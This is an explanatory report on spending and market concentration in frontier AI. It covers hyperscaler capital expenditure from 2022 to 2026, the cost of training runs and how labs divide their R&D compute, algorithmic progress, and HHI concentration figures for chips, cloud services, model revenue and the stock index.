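# Market Concentration and Spending on Frontier AI, Compared with Past Technology Investment Waves

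## Who pays for frontier AI, and how much

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A company develops one in a training run, a long computation on many thousands of specialised chips that produces the model's parameters (its internal numbers) from data. Answering users' requests, called inference, takes further computation. Training and inference both need chips, buildings to hold them and a great deal of electricity. A handful of American companies buy most of this equipment.

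Amazon, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Microsoft, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Oracle spent $381 billion in 2025, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), and their forecast spending for 2026 is about twice that. These sums are large enough to compare with the railway, electricity and telecom booms. Shareholders and lenders supply part of the money, so spending on AI depends partly on their willingness to keep funding it.

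### From chips to users

The chain starts with chipmakers, above all Nvidia, which sell processors to hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are companies that own very large data centres, chiefly the five named above. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Both rent out the chips' computing power, and their largest customers include AI labs, the companies or divisions that develop frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known independent labs, sell the use of their models to people and businesses.

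Contracts to rent computing power can run for years. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) cites an example from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. Anthropic has promised to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion for computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, or about $7 billion a year, whether it uses the power or not. Microsoft has to pay for much of the equipment before it receives most of that rent, and Anthropic has to find enough paying customers to cover the payments.

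Most of the large companies work at more than one point in the chain. Alphabet is a hyperscaler and, through Google DeepMind, an AI lab. It also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has begun selling them to other companies as complete systems. Meta is also both a hyperscaler and a lab, but it still rents extra capacity from CoreWeave. Microsoft rents computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic while training its own models, and according to Herrera it has strained to serve both. Amazon has a chip called Trainium, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed up for large amounts of it. Oracle supplies data-centre capacity to Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, its rivals in the cloud business.

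The hyperscalers also get most of their income from sources other than the labs. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft reported cloud revenue of more than $214 billion for the year to June, with nearly 90% from customers other than frontier model companies. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, and Amazon has its retail business. For now, the customers of large, profitable older businesses pay for most of the spending on frontier AI, and investors cover any shortfall. The labs' own customers pay a smaller part, and their spending has to grow a good deal to cover the cost of the equipment.

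### Four accounting terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings and servers. Operating cost is money spent on running them.

Suppose a company buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years. It rents them out for $2.5 billion a year and pays $0.5 billion a year for electricity, staff and repairs. The $6 billion is capital expenditure and the $0.5 billion is operating cost. In its accounts, the company spreads the $6 billion over six years instead of deducting it all from the first year's profit. The resulting charge of $1 billion a year is called depreciation. Before tax and interest, the company's profit is 2.5 − 0.5 − 1 = $1 billion in each of the six years.

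The company's free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, is 2 − 6 = −$4 billion in the first year and +$2 billion in each of the next five. Over the six years, profit and free cash flow both add up to $6 billion, but a company that buys a larger batch of servers every year can report healthy profits and negative free cash flow for as long as the expansion goes on.

Profit also depends on how long the company assumes its servers will last. If it assumes four years, depreciation rises to $1.5 billion a year and profit falls by half, though its cash is unchanged. In January 2023 Alphabet lengthened the assumed life of its servers from four years to six, and Wachter and Wachter report that this cut its depreciation for the year by $3.9 billion.

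From July to September 2026, Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion and the company spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, leaving free cash flow of −$9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Depreciation in the same quarter was only $8.4 billion, so most of the quarter's spending will reduce profit in later years.

### Spending by firm, 2022 to 2026

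Wachter and Wachter took each firm's capital expenditure from its annual reports and, for 2026, from forecasts its managers had made by that spring. Microsoft's filings include no forecast, so its 2026 figure is an estimate based on its quarterly spending and remarks to analysts.

| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
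| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The companies' combined spending barely changed in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out. It then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and forecasts imply a further 98% rise in 2026. Amazon's share falls from about two fifths in 2022 to about a quarter in the 2026 forecast because the other companies' spending grows faster. Over the same period, Microsoft's spending rises sevenfold and Oracle's thirteenfold.

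The 98% rise for 2026 is somewhat too high because the 2025 column uses financial years for Microsoft (ending in June) and Oracle (ending in May), while the 2026 column uses something close to the calendar year. The increase from 2025 to 2026 therefore covers about eighteen months of growth for both firms. Quarterly figures in the same paper allow a rough correction. Calendar 2025 spending comes to about $83 billion for Microsoft and $35 billion for Oracle, which raises the five-firm total for that year to about $413 billion. The 2026 rise is then a little over 80%, still the steepest in the table.

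Managers have raised their spending plans since the spring. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Charles Fitzgerald, a blogger who has tracked these figures for years, added up the latest quarter and the current guidance (a company's public forecast of its own results). His total covers four firms and leaves out Oracle.

| $ billion | Spent, July–September 2026 | 2026 guidance, January | 2026 guidance, July | 2026 guidance, October |
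|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 210 | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The quarter's $210 billion was 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' own statements support the table's figures. Alphabet reported $51,355 million for the quarter. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave both the $45.2 billion and the $170 billion on a call with analysts, and Herrera also reports Meta's ceiling of $145 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon repeated its $220 billion figure. Microsoft's forecast is the least formal of the four because the company gives forecasts only on the call, not in its written results (*FY27 Q1*).

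With the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expect from Oracle, the October figures for the five firms total between $785 billion and $805 billion. Outsiders did not expect this much spending even a few months ahead. When Alphabet gave its first figure for 2026 in February, up to $185 billion, analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). Alphabet raised its figure in July, when it planned to spend about 60% of the money on servers (S&P Global, 2026).

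### What the firms say about 2027

By the end of October 2026, none of these companies had given a dollar figure for 2027, but all had indicated that spending would grow. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capital expenditure to "increase significantly". Meta said in a filing earlier in the year that it expected its AI investments to keep growing. *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*, from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reported that Microsoft's CFO, Amy Hood, expects growth in the company's spending to speed up between January and June 2027. She attributed this to buying more chips, higher memory and storage prices, and capacity from outside suppliers that had been delayed from 2026.

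Oracle is the only one of the five to say when its capital expenditure should fall. Its finance chief told investors on October 28 that the decline should come in the financial year starting in June 2028, according to a market report in a Chinese business daily (罗 2026, *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*).

Outside estimates of spending in 2027 are around a trillion dollars. Fitzgerald thinks four firms will likely spend that much. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for five firms, based on signed contracts and leases that have yet to begin. For Microsoft, they rely on data-centre leases of this kind, which grew from $92.7 billion to $196.6 billion in nine months. The method is sensible, but the result is rough. Their steps for Oracle give about $68 billion for one financial year and $85–95 billion for the next, an average of roughly $80 billion, yet they use $105 billion for calendar 2027.

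Companies can also cut their planned spending. Hood told analysts in July that processors have short lead times and make up the largest part of Microsoft's spending, so the company can slow its purchases if demand weakens. Statements about 2027 are best read as intentions based on current demand, which Hood says still exceeds what Microsoft can supply.

### Why published totals differ

Published figures for AI spending in 2026 range from about $700 billion to well above $800 billion, and most are correct for what they count.

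Part of the gap comes from which companies are counted. Press reports usually add up four firms and leave out Oracle. Wachter and Wachter include Oracle but leave xAI and the neoclouds out of their main total. xAI is Elon Musk's AI lab, which SpaceX bought in February 2026 and which owns its data centres. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave alone spent $21.5 billion in 2025. Adding xAI and the neoclouds would raise the 2025 total by about $41 billion. They may add about $95 billion in 2026, which would raise the spring forecast from $755 billion to about $850 billion. None of these totals includes Chinese companies.

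Adding CoreWeave's capital expenditure to Microsoft's or Meta's does not count the same chips twice. When Meta rents from CoreWeave, Meta records the rent as an operating cost, and only CoreWeave records the chips as capital expenditure. Double counting can occur with landlords such as Applied Digital and Hut 8, which lease out whole data centres, because under some contracts the tenant also records the building as its own asset.

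Leases cause the most confusion. Accountants treat a long rental as a purchase (a finance lease) if it uses up most of the asset's life, and a shorter one as ordinary rent (an operating lease). Microsoft includes finance leases in its announced capital expenditure but not operating leases, so it announced $45.2 billion for July to September 2026 but paid $39.4 billion in cash. Meta adds only its repayments on finance leases. Amazon's guidance of $220 billion is for cash spending, but Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion for Amazon's latest quarter includes finance leases, so subtracting one from the other does not give what Amazon has left to spend.

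A change in an accounting assumption can move such a total by billions of dollars. In April Microsoft expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. In July it decided that its data centres and offices would last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease counts as a purchase if the building is expected to last 15 years, because it covers the building's whole life, but as rent if the building is expected to last 25. Microsoft therefore lowered its guidance to about $175 billion, and Hood told analysts that its plans had not otherwise changed. The later cut to $170 billion came from delays in capacity that outside suppliers were due to deliver.

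Not all of the money goes into AI, or into the United States. The companies report worldwide totals, so any comparison with the American economy is approximate. Amazon's capital expenditure also pays for warehouses, robots and a satellite network, and the company says in its guidance only that the majority is for AWS, its cloud division. A crude way to allow for non-AI spending is to treat all $155 billion spent in 2022 as ordinary business spending, which leaves about $600 billion of the $755 billion as the increase since the boom began.

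The totals exclude other equipment entirely. Some of Oracle's customers buy the chips themselves or pay for them in advance, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that the computing equipment in Oracle's data centres could cost 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle reports at the peak of its expansion. Alphabet's inventory, where it records the TPU systems it plans to sell, rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

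Rising prices also make the spending figures harder to interpret, because a dollar bought less hardware in 2026. In April, Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion, of which about $25 billion, or 13%, reflected higher component prices.

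## What it costs to develop a frontier model

Only part of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure goes towards developing frontier models. They also use the same data centres to answer users' requests, host other companies' websites and choose the advertisements on Facebook. The labs' spending is a better guide to the cost of developing a new model. In 2026, Anthropic and two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish some of their costs to sell shares.

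### The parts of the bill

Development starts with experiments, in which researchers train many small models to test changes to the design, data or training method. They then test the promising changes on larger models, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. They also run existing models to generate synthetic data, which is artificial text for training the next model. Many experiments fail, and labs never release some of the models they finish.

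The final training run produces the model that the public sees. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Post-training then uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Labs combine these two methods to teach models to reason at length before answering, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing.

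Labs also pay for people and data. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists skilled staff and computing power as the labs' largest costs. Labs rarely publish their data costs, which include licences for text and fees for specialists who write problems and grade answers.

Inference is a separate cost that rises with every request customers send, while the cost of developing a model stays the same however many people use it.

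### Pricing a final training run

The computing cost of a run depends on four numbers:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Chip speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, utilisation is the fraction of that speed it sustains on real work, and the factor of 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

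A training run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H800 chips would cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and sustains about 3.5 × 10^14 at 35% utilisation. At that speed, the run takes 2.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 80 million chip-hours. A lab could finish it in a hundred days with about 33,000 chips.

Denain and Wu (2026) use the same formula for Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assume 15% to 35% utilisation in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the cost of the same run varies almost fivefold.

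| Run | Utilisation | Price per chip-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, pretraining | 35% | $1.50 | $120 million |
| 10^26 operations, pretraining | 35% | $2.00 | $160 million |
| 10^26 operations, pretraining | 15% | $3.00 | $560 million |
| 10^25 operations, reinforcement learning | 10% | $2.00 | $56 million |

Reinforcement learning is expensive for the number of operations it uses, because the model generates its attempts piece by piece and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu put chip utilisation in this stage at 5–20% in one part of their article and 1–10% in another. At 10%, a stage with a tenth of the operations adds about a third to the cost.

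The H800 is no longer a fast chip. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The H100 has the same peak speed as the H800, so the average new TPU is about two and a half times as fast as either. A faster chip makes training cheaper only if its price per operation is lower, so if the TPU also rents for two and a half times as much, the cost of the run does not change.

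Prices also depend on the contract. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale prospectus that computing power bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than power under its multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The $2 price therefore suits a lab that booked its chips well in advance. At $4 an hour, the example would cost $320 million. A company that owns its chips, such as Google, may spend less than $2 an hour because it doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin.

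The $160 million excludes experiments before the run, any failed attempts, staff, data, and the hours when rented chips sit idle.

### How large the runs are

Outsiders have generally expected frontier training runs to use more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $800 million under the assumptions of the $160 million example.

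Costs have risen more slowly than computation because newer chips do more work per dollar. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024), an Epoch AI study, found that the hardware and energy cost of training the most computation-heavy models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. It estimated that chips and staff had each cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Google's first Gemini models, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held.

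At least one leading lab has not followed that trend. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. A fivefold yearly increase from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would have put the largest runs of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, more than 25 times what Kaplan reported for most of those Claude models.

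Under the example's assumptions, the final training run of a typical 2026 Claude model cost less than about $160 million. It could have cost several times that if the chips ran at low utilisation or if reinforcement learning made up much of the work. Even $560 million would be a small part of what Anthropic spends on computing.

### How labs divide their computing budgets

Final training runs take a small share of labs' spending on computing for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu compared two Chinese companies and OpenAI. For the Chinese companies, they took R&D computing costs from share-sale documents and matched them with the models each company released about three months later, because a lab pays for most of the work before the model appears. They then priced the final runs with the formula above. The figure for OpenAI comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

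| Lab and period | R&D computing, $ million | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, $ million (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |

The rest of the R&D computing went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. If OpenAI's ratio held at other leading labs, they would spend about $1.5 billion on other R&D computing for every $160 million they spent on final training runs.

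Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what has already worked elsewhere. MiniMax's high share fits this expectation, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo, whose training cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. With so few companies and such wide ranges, the data are weak evidence on whether companies that are catching up spend a larger share on final runs, but those runs are a minority of the spending in every case.

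These are shares of spending, and the shares of computing operations may differ. Chips sit idle more often during research, when a job fails or a researcher is deciding what to try next, so a dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final training run.

Epoch AI, using reporting by *The Information*, puts Anthropic's total costs for 2025 at about $9.7 billion. Of this, $4.1 billion went on computing to develop models and $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, so R&D took about 60% of the computing budget. The remaining $2.9 billion covered staff, data, sales and everything else.

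R&D still took more than half of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, even though sales grew very fast. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the total at $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on R&D computing in six months, more than in all of 2025. Its total spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in this spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

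Inference and development are also becoming harder to tell apart, because labs now use their own models as researchers and programmers. Anthropic estimated that research done by AI used about 12% of its R&D computing during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI programs that write and test software), valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. The chips do the same kind of work whether a model is helping a researcher or answering a customer, but only the research use belongs in the cost of the next model.

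### Algorithmic progress

Anthropic could advance the frontier with fairly small training runs because improved methods gave the same capability with less computation. Kaplan wrote that such algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) combined scores from many tests to place models on a single scale. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations and $160 million today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations and $27 million a year later. After two years it would cost less than $5 million, so the first lab to reach a capability pays far more for it than the labs that follow.

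The estimate also gives a rough check on Kaplan's claim. If a lab uses five times as many operations each year, in line with Epoch AI's trend, and better methods make each operation worth six of the previous year's, its effective computation grows thirtyfold a year, and the two causes contribute almost equally. If the number of operations in Anthropic's runs grew much less than fivefold a year, better methods must account for most of its gains, as Kaplan says.

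Test scores reflect improvements in both pretraining and post-training, while pretraining loss reflects only the first. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. Labs often express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between four equally likely continuations. Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning and that labs can use it to forecast how strong a model will be.

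In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on its own code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More computation is unlikely to explain the change, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in computation lowers loss by less than the one before. Better methods or data are a more likely cause. The result covers only one company and one kind of text, so it does not replace the sixfold yearly estimate for the industry.

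Labs' spending on algorithmic progress goes mainly to experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the computation used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements that went into Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that took significant resources, that computation doubled every year.

Some improvements also bring large gains only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Using hypothetical numbers, Davidson supposes that it might save 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A lab that could run only small experiments would probably drop the idea. Kaplan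 can therefore credit algorithms with most of the recent gains and still call computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

There is dispute over how much of the progress comes from computing power and how much from the people and AI systems doing the research. METR's outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Readers cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

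Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. In the paper's simple model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI. If AI quadruples labour and computing stays the same, progress is only 2.1 times as fast, because there aren't enough chips to test the extra ideas. If computing quadruples too, progress is four times as fast. On this view, AI that makes researchers more productive gives a lab a strong reason to spend more on chips for experiments, and Anthropic's R&D computing has grown quickly. The exponents are a modelling choice, though Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on them.

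### Capital expenditure as a measure of development spending

OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic will spend close to $30 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third. The two companies' spending would total about $80 billion, a tenth of the capital expenditure the five largest hyperscalers plan for this year.

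But the two sums measure different things. The labs' $80 billion is mostly a year's rent, while the hyperscalers are buying equipment they will rent out for several years, and some of it is not yet running. The $80 billion also includes inference but excludes Google and Meta, which develop models in their own data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that such companies do not publish the revenues and profits of their AI research units. The cloud companies do not report AI separately from their conventional services either, and those services probably still bring in most of their cloud revenue.

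Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. If all five put 60% of their computing power into R&D, as Anthropic did in 2025, they used less than 30% of the world total to develop their models. Final training runs, at about a tenth of R&D, used less than 3%. The 60% is a guess for the other four labs, and Google and Meta may well use a smaller share for development because they have billions of users to serve.

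Capital expenditure therefore greatly overstates what companies spend on developing frontier models and understates how fast that spending is growing. Four hyperscalers' capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 84% higher than a year before, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing budgets are growing three- and fourfold a year. Capital expenditure better indicates how much computing power labs will be able to rent over the next few years, and a cut in it would affect development only after a delay.

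A company's capital expenditure can overstate or understate what it spends on its own models. SpaceX, which owns xAI, built data centres for its own models and now rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google, so part of its spending supports its rivals' work. Anthropic's capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, about a twentieth of its computing bill, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). That figure will probably rise, because Anthropic has begun to buy chips for data centres that other companies operate, and Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of a data centre's cost. As it buys more of them, a larger share of the industry's equipment spending will appear in the labs' accounts, and totals that count only the hyperscalers will miss it.

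## Why a few companies dominate

Five hyperscalers do most of the buying, and about five labs make the leading American models. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, an asset or a stock index, and it varies considerably along the AI supply chain. One Taiwanese company earns nearly three quarters of contract chipmaking revenue. The two largest independent labs, by contrast, swapped ranks in 2026, and rivals that give their models away are only a few months behind them.

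### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with a 40% share adds 1,600, while two firms with 20% each add a total of 800.

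The index for the five hyperscalers' forecast capital expenditure in 2026 comes to about 2,200:

| Firm | 2026 forecast, $ billion | Share of the five-firm total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 26.5% | 702 |
| Alphabet | 180 | 23.8% | 568 |
| Microsoft | 175 | 23.2% | 537 |
| Meta | 135 | 17.9% | 320 |
| Oracle | 65 | 8.6% | 74 |
| Total | 755 | 100% | 2,201 |

That is close to 2,000, the figure for five firms with equal shares. The same sum for 2022, when Amazon's share was larger, is about 2,750, so spending among the five has become more even.

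The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The 2,200 is not directly comparable, because it is based on capital expenditure, which measures what firms buy. Antitrust shares are usually shares of sales, in a market made up of products that customers can substitute for one another. Meta has no cloud division, so it does not compete with Amazon for cloud customers, and part of Amazon's $200 billion goes on warehouses. The calculation also leaves out every other buyer. If xAI and the neoclouds spend a further $95 billion, the index falls to between about 1,740 and 1,860, depending on how that money divides among them.

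### Chips

Most chip designers own no factories and pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to make their chips. Taiwan's TSMC had a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% (Evertiq, *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record*, 2026). These three shares alone give an HHI of about 5,300. The figures cover all contract-made chips, including those for phones and cars.

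Nvidia has about 90% of the market among AI chip designers, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese business report. Its best chips sell for around $30,000 each at a profit margin of 75%, about 20 percentage points above its nearest competitor's.

The 90% probably counts only chips that chip companies sell to others, which leaves out most of the chips Google has designed for itself. It cannot be a share of all AI computing power, because Google's own chips, called TPUs, make up nearly a fifth of the world total. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 and that TPUs provide about three quarters of this.

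Nvidia also depends on a few large customers, with the top four or five accounting for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Buyers that large can afford to develop substitutes, and several are doing so. Google and Amazon now sell their own chips to other companies, and OpenAI is designing one with Broadcom. AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics chips, more than doubled its data-centre revenue in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. Huxiu also cites a count of about 150 companies with more than 200 AI chip designs in development. Few of them have Nvidia's scale, software or long-standing claim on TSMC's most advanced production lines.

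China is partly a separate market. Domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon now make more than half of AI chip sales there, though Nvidia's chips still lead in training frontier models, as Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

### Computing power

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated during the boom. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Epoch AI converts every chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents based on peak speed, which is only a rough guide to how much work a chip does in practice, and its estimates miss some owners.

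The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits it to the cloud companies. A separate Epoch AI dataset estimates how much computing power five leading labs were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Lab | Computing power used, thousand H100 equivalents | 90% range |
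|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| xAI | 615 | 551–700 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. Google's and Meta's ranges are wide because outsiders do not know how they divide their chips between their labs and other uses, such as choosing advertisements.

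### Cloud services

Cloud computing is less concentrated than chipmaking. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. With the smaller firms on Synergy's list, these shares give an HHI of about 1,360, well below the 1,800 threshold.

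The three leaders' combined share of the cloud market rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025 (Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025), then fell back to 61% in 2026. Amazon lost three percentage points in a year and Google gained three. SpaceX entered the top ten with 3%, as did Anthropic with 2%, though Anthropic rents the computers its service runs on.

These figures cover every kind of cloud service, from storing files to training models. The big companies' share of AI chips suggests that a market for AI computing alone would look more concentrated.

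### Model revenue

Labs usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. At the start of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of $30 billion, including $9 billion for Anthropic. By late August, the total had reached $105 billion and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI (You and Bye, *An update on AI's most important number*, 2026). Anthropic reported about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's figure was about $50 billion a month later, according to The Wall Street Journal.

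Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently, so the real gap between them is smaller than it appears. When another company sells access to its models, Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI recorded only 20% of it before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The $70 billion figure for OpenAI in Parekh's *AI* (2026) counts partners' sales in full, as Axios reported in October. On a similar basis, Anthropic led by perhaps $10 billion.

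Google and Meta do not publish their labs' revenue, so no one can reliably calculate market shares for the model business. Two independent labs have far more revenue than the others, but Google competes with both and can pay for its models from its advertising business.

### Weight in the stock index

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, weighted roughly by the market value of their shares. Its ten largest companies made up roughly a quarter of the index at the top of the dot-com boom in March 2000. At the end of 2025, the ten largest made up about 40%, so a fund tracking the index had about $40 of every $100 in ten companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon.

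Index weight depends on share prices, so a company can have a high weight despite strong competition, or a low one with almost no competitors. TSMC earns nearly three quarters of foundry revenue but has no weight in the S&P 500 because it is Taiwanese. Amazon's share of the cloud market fell in 2026 while its cloud revenue rose by 39%, and investors may care more about the revenue. Index weights measure how exposed savers are to a few companies, but not whether those companies' customers have alternatives.

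Share prices can rise because profits rise or because investors pay more for each dollar of profit. In *Are we seeing another dot-com moment?*, Aquije Ballon and Ortiz Chavez found that higher valuations were the main source of the S&P 500's gains between 1997 and 1999, especially among technology companies, while profit growth accounted for most of the gains between 2023 and 2025. On that evidence, the largest companies' current weight in the index is better supported than it was in 2000, at least while their profits hold up.

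### Fixed costs and scale

Developing a model costs the same however many people use it, so the yearly cost per user is F/n + c, where F is the yearly development cost, n is the number of users, and c is the yearly cost of answering one user's requests.

Suppose two labs each spend $9 billion a year on development, about Anthropic's annual rate of spending on R&D computing in early 2026, and serving each user costs $60 a year. A lab with 150 million users needs $60 + $60 = $120 a year from each to cover its costs. A lab with 15 million users needs $600 + $60 = $660. If the models are equally good, the smaller lab must either charge 5.5 times as much, lose money, or spend less on development and fall behind.

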